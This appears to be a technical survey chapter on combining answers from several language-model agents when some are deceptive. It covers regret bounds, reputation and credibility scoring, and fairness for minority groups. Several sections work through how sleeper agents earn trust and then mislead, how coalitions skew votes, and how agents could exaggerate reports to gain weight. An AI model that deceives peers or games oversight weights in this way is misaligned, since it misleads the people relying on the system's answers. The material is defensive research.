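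A deceptive majority also reverses the theoretical advantage. When two agents are right 20% of the time and a third is right 80% of the time, the formula of Ai and colleagues gives the correct answer a smaller expected lead under Inverse Surprising Popularity than under majority voting, by 0.108 votes. One version of Optimal Weight uses the answers from Inverse Surprising Popularity in place of labels. If those answers mostly follow the coalition, the deceptive agents will appear most reliable and get the largest weights.

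## Online learning of weights and what a regret bound promises

Labelled questions expose a coalition only if its members behave the same way on them as they do later. If the system learns the correct answer after every task, the aggregator can instead update its weights as it runs. Some of these methods have a guarantee that holds even when most agents are deceptive.

### Prediction with expert advice

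Computer scientists call this problem prediction with expert advice, and here the experts are the agents. All N agents answer each task, and the aggregator uses its current weights to combine their answers into one. Each agent then receives a loss between 0 and 1 based on feedback, and the aggregator updates the weights before the next task.

After T tasks, the aggregator's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single agent in hindsight. If the aggregator made 230 errors in 1,000 tasks and the best agent made 200, the regret is 30. With a good method, regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per task shrinks towards zero.

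### Multiplicative weights

The standard method is multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge. Every agent starts with a weight of 1. After each task, the aggregator multiplies agent i's weight by a factor that depends on its loss ℓ_i:

w_i ← w_i × e^(−ηℓ_i).

The learning rate η sets how much a wrong answer reduces an agent's weight. With η = 0.5, a wrong answer multiplies the weight by 0.61, and a right answer leaves it unchanged. Some reputation systems update their credibility scores in a similar way.

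The aggregator then follows one agent chosen at random, with probability equal to that agent's share of the total weight. If one of three agents gets the first task wrong, its share for the second task is 23%, and the other two have 38% each. When the answers are forecasts, the aggregator can use their weighted average instead if the loss is convex, as squared error is.

Algorithms in many fields use this kind of update, and their proofs usually track an exponential potential function (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012, *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*). For Hedge, the potential is the total weight W of all agents, which starts at N. The proof compares upper and lower bounds on the final value of W.

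The first is a lower limit. W is at least the best agent's final weight, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that agent's total loss.

The upper limit on W comes from the aggregator's own losses. When agents with large shares do badly, W falls sharply, and the aggregator is likely to have followed one of them. If the aggregator's expected loss on a task is ℓ, that task multiplies W by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), by a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma. After T tasks with a total expected loss of L, W is therefore at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

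The lower limit cannot exceed the upper one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large because the aggregator learns slowly, and a large η makes the second term large because it overreacts. The best choice is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

With five agents and 1,000 tasks, Hedge is expected to make at most 28 more errors than the best agent, or 2.8 per 100 tasks. With 10,000 tasks, the limit is 90, or 0.9 per 100.

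### What the bound assumes

The proof doesn't depend on how the losses arise. The tasks can come in any order, and the agents can lie, collude or change their behaviour at any time, as long as nobody can predict the aggregator's random choices. Suppose four deceptive agents always give the same wrong answer, and one honest agent errs on 200 of 1,000 tasks. A majority vote is wrong on every task, while Hedge is expected to make at most 228 errors.

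The number of deceptive agents has little effect on the regret bound, because the bound grows only with the square root of ln N. If an attacker added a million agents, the bound would rise from 28 extra errors to 83.

The aggregator needs a loss for every agent after each task, including the agents it did not follow. If it learns only how the chosen agent did, the standard bounds grow with the number of agents N as √(N ln N) instead of √(ln N). Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, simulated both situations with five crowd workers and a related updating rule. The most accurate worker had over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds with feedback on everyone, and nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds with feedback on one worker per round.

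For the bound to guarantee a low error rate, at least one agent must also be good. Regret is measured against the best agent, so if that agent errs on 40% of tasks, zero regret still means a 40% error rate. The bound also covers only the total regret over the run, so all 28 extra errors could concern one minority group. Some methods therefore limit the regret for each group separately.

An ordinary weighted vote doesn't have the same guarantee, because an adversary can predict its result. Suppose one agent always says yes, another always says no, and the correct answer is always the opposite of the vote. The vote is wrong every time, while one of the two agents is right at least half the time.

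But random choice loses accuracy when the agents are honest. The earlier team of five independent agents, each right 80% of the time, reached 94.2% accuracy by majority vote. Hedge follows one agent at a time, so it would be right only 80% of the time. Its regret would still be about zero, because regret compares it only with the best single agent.

### A sleeper against Hedge

Suppose honest agents err on 20% of tasks, and a sleeper gains trust by getting the first 90 tasks right, then gets every later task wrong.

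After 90 tasks, each honest agent has made 18 mistakes on average and the sleeper none. From then on, the sleeper makes one mistake per task and an honest agent makes 0.2, so the sleeper's lead shrinks by 0.8 per task. It disappears after

18 / 0.8 = 22.5 tasks.

The sleeper can therefore give about 23 wrong answers before its weight falls to that of an honest agent. This number doesn't depend on the learning rate, because two agents have equal weights under Hedge whenever their total losses are equal. If feedback arrives 50 tasks late, the number rises to about 73.

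The learning rate does affect how much harm those answers do. With four honest agents and the best η for 1,000 tasks, about 0.11, the sleeper has 66% of the total weight when it starts to deceive. Its share falls below half after eight wrong answers. Over the 23 tasks, the aggregator's expected error rate is about 54%, compared with 20% for an honest agent.

The bound still holds, because it limits only the total regret over the whole run. During the first 90 tasks, the aggregator often followed an agent that was always right, so it made about 7.5 fewer errors than an honest agent would have. The sleeper's deception later caused about 9.7 extra errors. The regret after 1,000 tasks is therefore about 2, far below the limit of 28. But an attacker may care only about those 23 tasks, and the owner may lose far more on them than it gained from the earlier correct answers.

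A sleeper can also repeat the attack. After 23 wrong answers, it can regain its lead with another 90 right ones. In the long run it errs on about 20% of tasks, as an honest agent does, so total loss can't be used to tell them apart.

Hao and Duan derive a general formula for how long a more accurate worker needs to overtake an established one. The time is at most

ln(weight ratio) / (αΔ),

rounded up, where α is the learning rate and Δ is the difference in average loss per task. In the sleeper case, the logarithm is about 18α and Δ is 0.8, which again gives 23 tasks. They write that the time doesn't depend on how long the established worker has been active. That is true for a given weight ratio, but the ratio itself grows exponentially with the established worker's lead. A sleeper that is right on 900 tasks instead of 90 starts 180 mistakes ahead and can give 225 wrong answers.

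### Shifting regret

The usual remedy is to compare the aggregator with a stronger benchmark. Shifting regret is the aggregator's total loss minus that of the best sequence of agents, where the sequence may switch agents a limited number of times. In the sleeper case, the best sequence follows the sleeper for 90 tasks and then switches to an honest agent. This sequence makes 182 errors in 1,000 tasks, compared with 200 for the best single agent.

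A bound on shifting regret follows from the bound already given. Treat every possible sequence as an imaginary agent and run Hedge on all of them. With five agents, 1,000 tasks and at most one switch, there are about 20,000 sequences, and the limit is

√(1,000 × ln 20,000 / 2) ≈ 70.

The shifting bound is sometimes weaker than the ordinary one. Here it allows 182 + 70 = 252 errors, while the ordinary bound allows 228. It helps more when behaviour changes after a long time. If a run lasts 10,000 tasks and the sleeper is right on the first 5,000, the shifting bound allows about 1,250 errors and the ordinary one about 2,090.

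Fixed Share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998, achieves nearly the same bound without listing the sequences. After each Hedge update, the aggregator takes a small fraction of every agent's weight and divides it equally among all the agents. This keeps every agent's share from falling close to zero, so a reliable agent can regain influence quickly.

For example, if η = 0.28 and the aggregator redistributes 0.1% of the weight after each task, a sleeper that was right on 900 tasks falls behind the honest agents after about 24 wrong answers instead of 225.

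Unfortunately, Fixed Share also discounts past bad behaviour. Suppose an agent lies on 1,000 tasks and then becomes perfectly accurate. Under Hedge, it needs 4,000 right answers to catch up with the honest agents. Under Fixed Share with the same settings, it needs fewer than 100. A designer has to choose between discounting an agent's good record quickly and counting its bad record for a long time.

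### Learning the best committee

Shifting regret still compares the aggregator with one agent at a time. *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) instead compares it with the best possible vote. Regret is then the accuracy of that vote minus the accuracy of the vote the system used, summed over all tasks. Both of the paper's proposed algorithms require a score for every agent's answer on every task.

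Successive Expert Elimination gives each remaining agent one vote. It starts with all the agents and keeps a confidence interval for each agent's reliability. Liu and Etesami prove that, for independent agents, the best committee consists of the K most reliable agents for some K, so the algorithm doesn't need to test every combination. When the intervals of two agents no longer overlap, it checks whether the committee would do at least as well without the weaker agent and those ranked below it. If so, it removes them permanently.

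The regret of this algorithm grows in proportion to

N × log(T) / ε²,

where ε is the smallest difference in reliability between any two agents. Halving ε makes the bound four times as large. Two copies of one model have the same reliability, so the bound does not apply to a team that contains both.

The other algorithm, θ-weighted majority voting, keeps every agent but gives their votes different weights. Before each task, it takes the upper end of every agent's confidence interval and computes the weights that would make the vote most accurate if those values were true. This requires considering every pattern of right and wrong answers, of which there are 512 for nine agents and over a million for 20. The weights cannot be negative, so the algorithm can ignore a deceptive agent but cannot reverse its vote.

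The √(NT log T) regret bound for weighted voting requires an extra assumption about how errors in the reliability estimates affect the vote. Without that assumption, Liu and Etesami prove a bound roughly 2^N times as large, or about 512 times for nine agents.

Both algorithms also assume that each agent's reliability stays the same, so their guarantees don't cover a sleeper. Their estimates average an agent's whole record. As with Hedge, a sleeper with 90 right answers must give 23 wrong ones before its estimate falls below 80%. Elimination can also permanently remove an honest agent during the sleeper's good period.

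Liu and Etesami write that their guarantees remain valid when the agents' errors are correlated, because the algorithms use only each agent's own reliability. The estimates of each agent's reliability do remain valid, but the formula for the committee's accuracy multiplies probabilities as though errors were independent. For the earlier team of three in which one agent copies another, the formula gives 89.6%, while the true accuracy is 80%.

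The experiments used nine open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA (common sense) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). The table compares the accuracy of the best possible vote, the algorithm, and the best of the nine models in a separate test. That model was phi-4 in every case.

| Questions and number of models | Algorithm | Best possible vote | Accuracy reached | Best single model |
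|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 9 | Weighted voting | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| CommonsenseQA, 9 | Elimination | 80.7% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| CommonsenseQA, 5 | Elimination | 81.0% | 81.0% | 78.9% |
| BoolQ, 9 | Weighted voting | 76.3% | 67.5% | 71.6% |
| BoolQ, 5 | Weighted voting | 73.5% | 73.5% | 71.6% |

On GSM8K, the weighted vote only matched phi-4. The gain of about two points on CommonsenseQA may not be real, because two sets of measurements differ by as much. In a test with three models, the best committee was a single model with 81.0% accuracy, but no model scored above 78.9% in the separate test. With nine models on BoolQ, voting could in theory have beaten phi-4 by almost five points, but the algorithm finished four points below it.

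The algorithms learned much faster than the two general-purpose methods that Liu and Etesami compared them with. On GSM8K with nine models, the regret was 587 for weighted voting and 3,443 for the zooming algorithm, which searches a continuous space of possible weights. But the comparison did not include Hedge, and none of the models had instructions to deceive.

### Why Hedge rewards exaggeration

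An agent that knows the updating rule may change its reports to gain weight. Hao and Duan study crowd workers who report how probable it is that one of two answers is right. The loss is the squared distance between the report and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. A worker who believes that the probability is q, but reports r, can expect Hedge to multiply the worker's weight by

q × e^(−η(1−r)²) + (1 − q) × e^(−ηr²).

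If q = 0.8 and η = 1, an honest report gives an expected factor of 0.874, while a report of 90% gives 0.881. Over 100 such tasks, this small difference makes the expected weight 2.2 times as large. Exaggeration raises the expected weight because the exponential function reduces the weight less than proportionally when the loss is large, so the chance of a very small loss outweighs the risk of a large one.

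Their remedy replaces the exponential with a straight line:

w_i ← w_i × (1 − α × squared loss).

The expected weight now depends only on the expected squared loss, which is (r − q)² + q(1 − q). This is smallest when r = q, so honest reporting gives the highest expected weight. But this comes with a weaker guarantee, since Hao and Duan's regret bound is 3√(T ln N / 2), three times the bound for Hedge.

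They also prove that two methods described earlier have problems in their setting. When reliability is estimated from agreement, as in the Dawid–Skene model, a worker can gain weight by siding with the expected majority. The median's regret can grow in proportion to T even when everyone is honest, because one perfectly accurate worker cannot outweigh the rest.

The effect of exaggeration depends on the learning rate. At η = 0.11, the best rate for five agents and 1,000 tasks, a worker who believes 80% does best by reporting 81%. Hao and Duan prove that exaggeration pays off under Hedge, but not that it ruins the regret bound. In their simulations with 50 workers, Hedge's average regret did not fall over time. Such slight exaggeration could hardly cause this, so the simulated workers presumably misreported by more than was in their interest.

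Their own rule rewards truthful reports only from workers who want a large weight. But a worker's influence depends on its share of the total weight, and a worker can sometimes expect a larger share by reporting something other than its true belief. Suppose α = 0.3 and two workers have equal weights. If one always reports 100% and the other believes 80%, the second worker gets the largest expected share by reporting 77%.

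Weight is useful to a deceptive agent only for changing the final answer. A sleeper may report truthfully for a long time under Hao and Duan's rule and then lie when the answer matters. It is unknown whether language models would exaggerate to gain weight. They would need a reason, such as training that rewards influence.

Feedback does not have to be perfect. If each label is wrong with probability at most ε, the misreport that benefits an agent most differs from the truth by at most ε, and the limit on average regret rises by 2ε. If 5% of labels are wrong, the limit rises by 0.1 per task on a loss scale from 0 to 1. This assumes that label errors are independent of the reports, which would not be true if a deceptive agent could influence the labels.

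Hao and Duan also trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to predict whether a radio channel was busy. Their rule produced a higher win rate than the other rules they tested. The win rate was the share of questions that the trained model got right and the original model got wrong. It does not subtract the answers that training turned from right to wrong, so a higher win rate need not mean higher accuracy.

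### Routing and the meaning of fairness in SRLA

A system can also use learned weights to decide which agents receive each task. *Game-Theoretic Multi-LLM Routing for Safer Agents in the Wild*, by Wang, Shen and colleagues, proposes Stackelberg-Routed Leverage-Score Aggregation (SRLA), which treats the agents as points in a road network. The penalty for sending a task through an agent combines the agent's prediction loss with the delay caused by congestion.

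In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and the others respond. SRLA uses this idea to fix the network's layout as a set of parallel paths. Wang and colleagues say this limits the price of anarchy, the ratio of the total cost when everyone chooses selfishly to the lowest possible total cost. A limit of 2, for instance, means that selfish choices can at most double the lowest possible cost.

To combine predictions, SRLA adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss of the combined prediction. Wang and colleagues report that this process approaches a form of correlated equilibrium, in which no participant gains by departing from its recommended action. The weights also use leverage scores, which in statistics measure how strongly one data point can pull a fitted model towards itself. The scores are meant to stop a single overconfident, biased agent from dominating the result.

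They describe the limit on any one agent's influence as both a safety property and a fairness property. Fairness here means a balance of power among agents, which implies nothing about error rates for different groups of people. In the earlier three-agent example, majority voting raised the minority group's error rate even though no agent dominated.

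## Reputation systems for language model agents

Hedge needs a loss for every agent after every task. Some systems get feedback only on whether their final answer was good, and others get no outside feedback. Designers of such systems often use reputation, a running score that a program computes from an agent's past behaviour and uses to set that agent's influence.

### How reputation differs from reliability and from a Hedge weight

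Unlike estimated reliabilities, most reputation scores cannot be checked against labelled questions, and unlike Hedge weights, they have no regret bound. The designer decides what counts as good behaviour and how fast the score reacts, so a score of 0.45 need not mean that the agent is right 45% of the time. This freedom also lets the designer use less rigorous evidence, such as a judge model's opinion or a sudden change in an agent's answers.

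One of the simplest examples is the beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail published in 2002. After g good results and b bad ones, an agent's score is

(g + 1) / (g + b + 2).

Eight good results and two bad ones give 75%. If a program checks the results against correct answers, this score is also an estimate of reliability.

Many versions multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor before adding each new result. Suppose an agent gives 90 good answers and then only bad ones, like the sleeper that exploited Hedge. Its score would take 90 bad answers to fall to 50% without forgetting, but only seven to fall below 50% with a factor of 0.9. The same factor also lets an agent with a long bad record climb back above 50% after only seven good answers, a drawback shared with Fixed Share.

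### Why marketplace ratings fit debate badly

In an online marketplace, a buyer deals with one seller and rates that seller. Registries for AI agents now use the same approach. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, includes a registry for posting and reading feedback on agents.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, give two reasons why marketplace ratings are poorly suited to debate. First, the user sees only the joint answer, so a rating does not show what each agent contributed. If the answer is wrong, the agent that proposed it, the agents it persuaded and the agents that objected all get the same bad rating. Second, the ratings depend on honest work eventually leading to visibly good results. When a deceptive agent has persuaded the others to agree, the wrong answer looks well supported, and the user may rate it highly.

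The first objection is weaker if the system stores every agent's answer and later learns the correct one. It can then score each agent separately, and the scores are easy to compare because all agents answer the same question. However, these scores don't measure how an agent influences the others. An agent could persuade its peers of a wrong answer, switch back to the right one before the vote and keep a perfect record.

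### Credibility scoring

In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) try to infer each agent's contribution to the joint answer. All agents start with the same credibility score. For each question, they answer alone, exchange messages over randomly drawn links and may revise their answers. A coordinator, which is given the agents' scores, then combines their answers into a final one.

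A judge model then gives the final answer a reward r between −1 and 1. It also reads the messages and divides responsibility for the answer among the agents. Agent i's share is its contribution C_i, and the shares add up to 1. The system updates each score with

new score = old score × (1 + η × C_i × r),

where the learning rate η is 0.1 in the experiments. An agent that talks the team into a wrong answer has a high contribution, so its score falls faster than the others'.

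Ebrahimi and colleagues publish the scores from one multiple-choice question that a team of five got wrong, for a reward of −1. The judge gave agent 3, whose score was 0.4034, a contribution of 0.40. The formula gives

0.4034 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.40) = 0.3873.

The published new score is 0.3951. All five published scores fit the formula if the system rescales the results to keep their total constant, which here raises each one by about 2%. Agent 1's contribution was 0, so rescaling raised its score from 0.4841 to 0.4940 even though the team was wrong. Without rescaling, 17 penalties of this size would halve an agent's score.

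The update resembles Hedge, but Hedge uses each agent's own loss. Here, all agents share one reward, so only the judge's division of responsibility separates honest agents from deceptive ones. If the judge always gave each of five agents a share of 0.2, rescaling would cancel every update to the scores.

The published example suggests that this division of blame can be hard to justify. The correct answer was B, but the team answered C. Agent 3 started with B and has no recorded answer of C, yet it received 40% of the blame. Agent 5 answered C throughout and received 20%, which left its score unchanged.

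When agents don't communicate and a fixed rule combines their answers, the system can use Shapley values instead. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the reward when its answer joins the others, taken over every order in which the agents could join. Suppose two deceptive agents vote no and an honest one correctly votes yes. Let the reward be 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for a tie or no votes. The honest agent's Shapley value is 2/3 and each deceptive agent's is −5/6, so the three values add up to the team's reward of −1.

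Dividing by that total gives contributions of −2/3 for the honest agent and 5/6 for each deceptive one. The update then raises the honest agent's score by 6.7% and lowers the others by 8.3%, although the honest agent lost the vote. The drawback is that the calculation needs a reward for every subset of agents, and five agents have 32 subsets while ten have 1,024. If the agents communicate, each subset would have to hold its own discussion, so Ebrahimi and colleagues use a judge in that case.

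### Results with a majority of adversaries

The main tests used two honest agents and three adversaries instructed to introduce subtle errors. The agents and the coordinator ran on small open models, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. The table shows the coordinator's accuracy with and without credibility scores when agents communicated over random links.

| Agents' model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Multiple-choice mathematics and statistics | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
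|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 39.5% → 47.5% | 20.5% → 35.5% | 33.0% → 40.0% |
| Mistral, 7B | 6.0% → 12.0% | 12.0% → 21.0% | 6.0% → 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 65.0% → 75.5% | 17.5% → 43.0% | 65.0% with scores, no gain reported |

Credibility scores helped this coordinator in nearly every test, but the coordinator is a weak baseline. On GSM8K, a plain majority vote did better than credibility scoring, which is surprising when three of five agents are adversaries. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that adversaries occasionally changed their answers during the exchange and ended up with the correct one, so the teams did not always have a deceptive majority at the final answer. A coalition that kept to its wrong answer would be harder to beat.

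They also varied the number of adversaries from one to four on the multiple-choice questions. Accuracy with credibility scores stayed at about 31%, while the other methods never exceeded 24%. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so accuracy of 31% could not fall much before reaching chance. In another test with four adversaries, the scores also determined the order of the agents in a communication chain. The competing methods used an unordered chain, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the order from that of the weights.

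Gains were smaller when Llama agents answered without communicating and the system chose the answer closest in meaning to the weighted average. Compared with equal weights, credibility scores raised the share of fully correct answers by 3.6 points on GSM8K, 5.75 on MATH and 2 on the multiple-choice questions.

The system's accuracy depends on its judge. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54% when Llama 3.2 was the judge. This judge sometimes returned only two contributions for a team of five. When GPT-4o mini judged code, it often rewarded incorrect programs even though it received a reference solution and tests. The system scored 12–16% on 50 coding problems, compared with 32% for a single Llama agent before any communication.

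When the correct answer is available, the judge compares the final answer with it. But the system could then also score each agent's answer directly, without estimating contributions. When no correct answer is available, the judge must be able to evaluate the final answer without one. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it might then be better to give the question directly to the stronger judge.

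### MiniRep: checking the current answer as well as the record

When a reputation system gives more weight to agents with good records, a wrong answer from one of them can do more harm. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, ten agents must find the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents give the correct answer, (3, −1), and three deceptive agents with excellent records answer (3, 1). A vote weighted only by past performance returns the wrong answer if each deceptive agent has more than 7/3 times the weight of an honest one.

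MiniRep rates every answer before combining them. The rating is based partly on agreement with the other answers and partly on a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) that estimates whether the answer is correct. A separate network checks for signs of manipulation, such as text intended to override instructions.

The system uses these ratings to raise or lower the weight each agent has earned in the past. It also caps the total weight of agents built from the same model, since copies tend to make the same mistakes and an attacker could add many of them. It then selects some agents and combines their answers by weight. After it fixes the final answer, it updates its records of each agent's long-term quality, recent quality and suspicious behaviour.

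The cap works only if the system knows which model each agent runs on. A managed registry could record this, but an attacker could avoid the cap by registering false information. MiniRep's updates also don't use correct answers, so it shares some of the circularity of consensus-based trust weights. If most agents were deceptive, their agreement would count in their favour, and the small verifier would have to outweigh it.

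The seven attacks in the tests are of three kinds:

- **Coordination within a task.** The deceptive agents all give the same random wrong answer, search for the wrong answer that would do the most damage, or support one wrong conclusion with different arguments.
- **Timing.** The agents build up a reputation and then attack on every task, or attack with only some of their members at a time.
- **Small edits.** An agent takes an honest answer and changes one arithmetic operation or one boundary value.

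Each test had ten agents, three of them corrupted, and MiniRep selected seven. Zhang and colleagues combined the seven attacks with four mixes of strong and weak models and four choices of which agents to corrupt, giving 112 attack conditions for each of three datasets. Each dataset had 100 tasks. They compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including a majority vote and the beta reputation system. The table gives average scores, with the best competitor chosen separately for each cell.

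| Task and measure | No attack: best competitor | No attack: MiniRep | Attack: best competitor | Attack: MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, accuracy | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| Emotion labelling, all labels correct | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| Emotion labelling, partial credit (F1) | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |
| Python programming, passes tests | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |

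MiniRep was clearly successful on MATH. It beat every competitor in 84 of the 112 attack conditions, including 55 of the 56 in which all or most agents ran on strong models. It did so in only 29 of the other 56. Its results on emotion labelling and code were mixed.

Even on MATH, MiniRep's advantage may have little to do with deception. It led by 7.5 points without an attack and 7.6 points under attack, so it seems to choose better answers in general. The competitors that keep a history used the same quality estimates to update their scores after each task, but only MiniRep could use ratings of the current answers before deciding. These results don't show how much the reputation adds beyond the verifier.

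The two timing attacks are the most direct test of reputation. In eight conditions with these attacks on the programming tasks, MiniRep beat the best competitor five times, tied twice and lost once. It won by one to three programs out of 100, and Zhang and colleagues report no significance tests.

The main runs also left out debate. Every method received the same stored answers, which makes the comparison fair but gives deceptive agents no chance to persuade others. The results therefore cover wrong votes but not the spread of wrong answers between agents. Zhang and colleagues tested held-out attacks and other mixes of agents separately.

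### Agents that study their peers' records

The agents themselves can also keep track of which peers to trust. For instance, *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its own running estimate of its peers' reliability, so the system needs no central authority.

Language models don't automatically use a peer's track record. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to answer questions after reading five earlier rounds and the current answers of two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. In the test, the researchers swapped the peers' behaviour, so a model that relied on the record would have followed the peer that was now wrong. When the models could read the peers' reasoning, the swap changed their accuracy by no more than 5.4 points, because they were judging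 the current arguments and mostly ignoring the history.

Epistemic Context Learning handles the peers' past answers and their new ones in separate stages. In the first stage, the model sees only the earlier questions and its peers' answers to them, and writes a profile of each peer's reliability. In the second, it receives this profile, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the full history. Training also rewarded the smaller models for naming the most reliable peer in the first stage. When this reward was added to a single-stage model, accuracy on one mathematics test fell from 73.0% to 62.2%. The model had learned to guess the reliable peer from clues in the current round.

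In the adversarial tests, one of four peers always argued for the correct answer. The other three gave arguments with small errors that led to wrong answers. The table shows accuracy for the version of the method that names the most reliable peer, when the deciding model could read all four arguments.

| Deciding model and questions | Alone | Peers, no history | Epistemic Context Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
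| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 70.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro | 84.4% | 82.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 87.8% | 87.8% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 55.0% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.2, GPQA | 87.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, GPQA | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

Here, knowing whom to trust did improve the answers. But the tests used only 90 MMLU-Pro questions and 40 GPQA questions, and GPT-5.2's gain on GPQA was just one more correct answer. The design also makes a gain easier to achieve because one peer is never wrong, so a model that identified and copied this peer would score 100%.

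Epistemic Context Learning also makes a sleeper more dangerous. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap with this method, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. They reasonably take this as proof that the model now uses the record. But the models that ignored the record were much harder to fool this way, and Zhou and colleagues also warn about trusted peers that later fail or become compromised.

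### Identifying an adversary without benefiting from it

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), the agents negotiate instead of answering questions. Five parties have up to 15 rounds to agree on a deal, which needs four votes. One party secretly wants the talks to fail. Every game includes a deal that the four honest parties could accept and pass without the adversary. The same parties play 20 games, and only their trust scores carry over from one game to the next.

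After each game, every agent updates its trust in the others by counting good and bad behaviour for a beta reputation system, scoring them on a fixed rubric, or judging them by criteria it chooses. The detailed analysis covers Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, because other models either reached agreement almost every time or often accepted deals below their own minimum.

By the fifth game in the main setting, the agents usually identified the adversary, giving it the lowest trust score in 82.5–100% of assessments. The beta system was the most dependable method over the whole series, with at least 89% in every condition of that setting.

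Yet the scores alone did not significantly increase agreement in any condition. Sarker and colleagues then gave Grok agents the scores that earlier agents had formed, along with instructions for using them when proposing and voting. The table shows how often the parties reached a deal. Without trust scores, they reached one in 41.5% of games with two hard bargainers and 45.5% of games with one.

| How agents formed the scores | Two hard bargainers: scores only | Same scores with instructions | One hard bargainer: scores only | Same scores with instructions |
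|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation system | 45.5% | 49.0% | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Fixed rubric | 41.0% | 49.0% | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| Own criteria | 46.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 61.5% |

With one hard bargainer, the instructions raised agreement by 16.5–30.5 points, although the scores were no more accurate than before. With two hard bargainers, the gains were small enough to be due to chance. The same instructions with random scores, or with every score fixed at 0.5, did not significantly improve on having no trust scores, so the scores still had to be informative. Gemini identified the adversary at least as well as Grok when each used its best method, but instructions added at most 4 points to Gemini's agreement rate.

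The agents' private reasoning helps explain the failures. Some honest agents held out for a better deal even when they trusted the proposer. Others expected the adversary to vote no and concluded that the deal would fail, although it could pass without that vote. Robinson and colleagues found a similar gap between judgment and action when models judged malicious advice correctly but followed it anyway.

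The size of this effect may not carry over to debate, because reaching agreement in a negotiation differs from reaching a correct answer. The effect is still a reason to have a program apply trust scores as weights instead of printing them in a prompt and letting each agent decide how to use them.

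## What it means to protect a minority group

A weight or reputation score summarises an agent's whole record, so a good overall score can hide a bad record on a small group. An agent that is always right on 90% of cases and always wrong on the rest scores higher than one that is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. A system that must serve every group therefore has to measure errors for each group separately, and its designer has to decide which errors to compare.

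### Minorities of people and minorities of agents

A minority group is a set of people or cases that makes up a small share of the total, such as the speakers of a regional dialect. This is different from a minority of the agents, such as two deceptive agents in a team of seven. Resisting a few unusual agents can harm a minority group, because trimming outlying answers may discard the only agent that serves the group well.

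The two meanings are closest when a designer tells agents to play people from particular demographic groups. *From Single to Societal* (2025) found that such agents trusted personas of men and white people less, and that agents favoured peers from their own group. But an agent that plays a member of a group isn't necessarily more accurate for that group, so a balanced set of personas doesn't ensure balanced error rates.

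### Four definitions of fairness

Suppose that an aggregator answers yes-or-no questions about people in two groups, A and B. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the same share of yes answers in both groups:

P(ŷ = yes | A) = P(ŷ = yes | B).

This definition ignores whether the answers are right, so an auditor can check it without knowing the correct answers.

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires groups A and B to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of people who get a yes among those whose correct answer is no. The false negative rate is the share who get a no among those whose correct answer is yes.

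Equalized error rates require only that the average loss be the same in each group, whatever kind of mistake causes it. *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2018) proposes this criterion for settings such as medical treatment, where all errors may be equally harmful.

Worst-group error is the error rate of the group that the system serves worst:

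max(error on A, error on B).

Protecting a minority group means setting a standard for the result instead of comparing the groups. A group can also be defined by both a trait and the correct answer. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) used income data in which one group was Black people earning more than $50,000, about 1% of the records. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 55%, but 8% in the worst group. Group DRO, a training method that minimises the worst group's loss, raised these figures to 70% and 56%.

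The definitions can conflict when the correct answer is "yes" more often in one group than in another. The table shows four invented screening systems for a disease that affects half of group A and a fifth of group B.

| Screening system | Yes answers, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | False negative rate, A / B | Error, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 50% / 20% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
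| Demographic parity | 50% / 50% | 0% / 37.5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 30% |
| Equalized odds | 40% / 22% | 10% / 10% | 30% / 30% | 20% / 14% |
| Equalized error rates | 40% / 30% | 0% / 12.5% | 20% / 0% | 10% / 10% |

The system that is always right violates demographic parity. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) gives this problem as the motivation for equalized odds. The system that satisfies demographic parity does so by wrongly diagnosing 30% of group B with the disease, and it has the highest worst-group error of the four systems.

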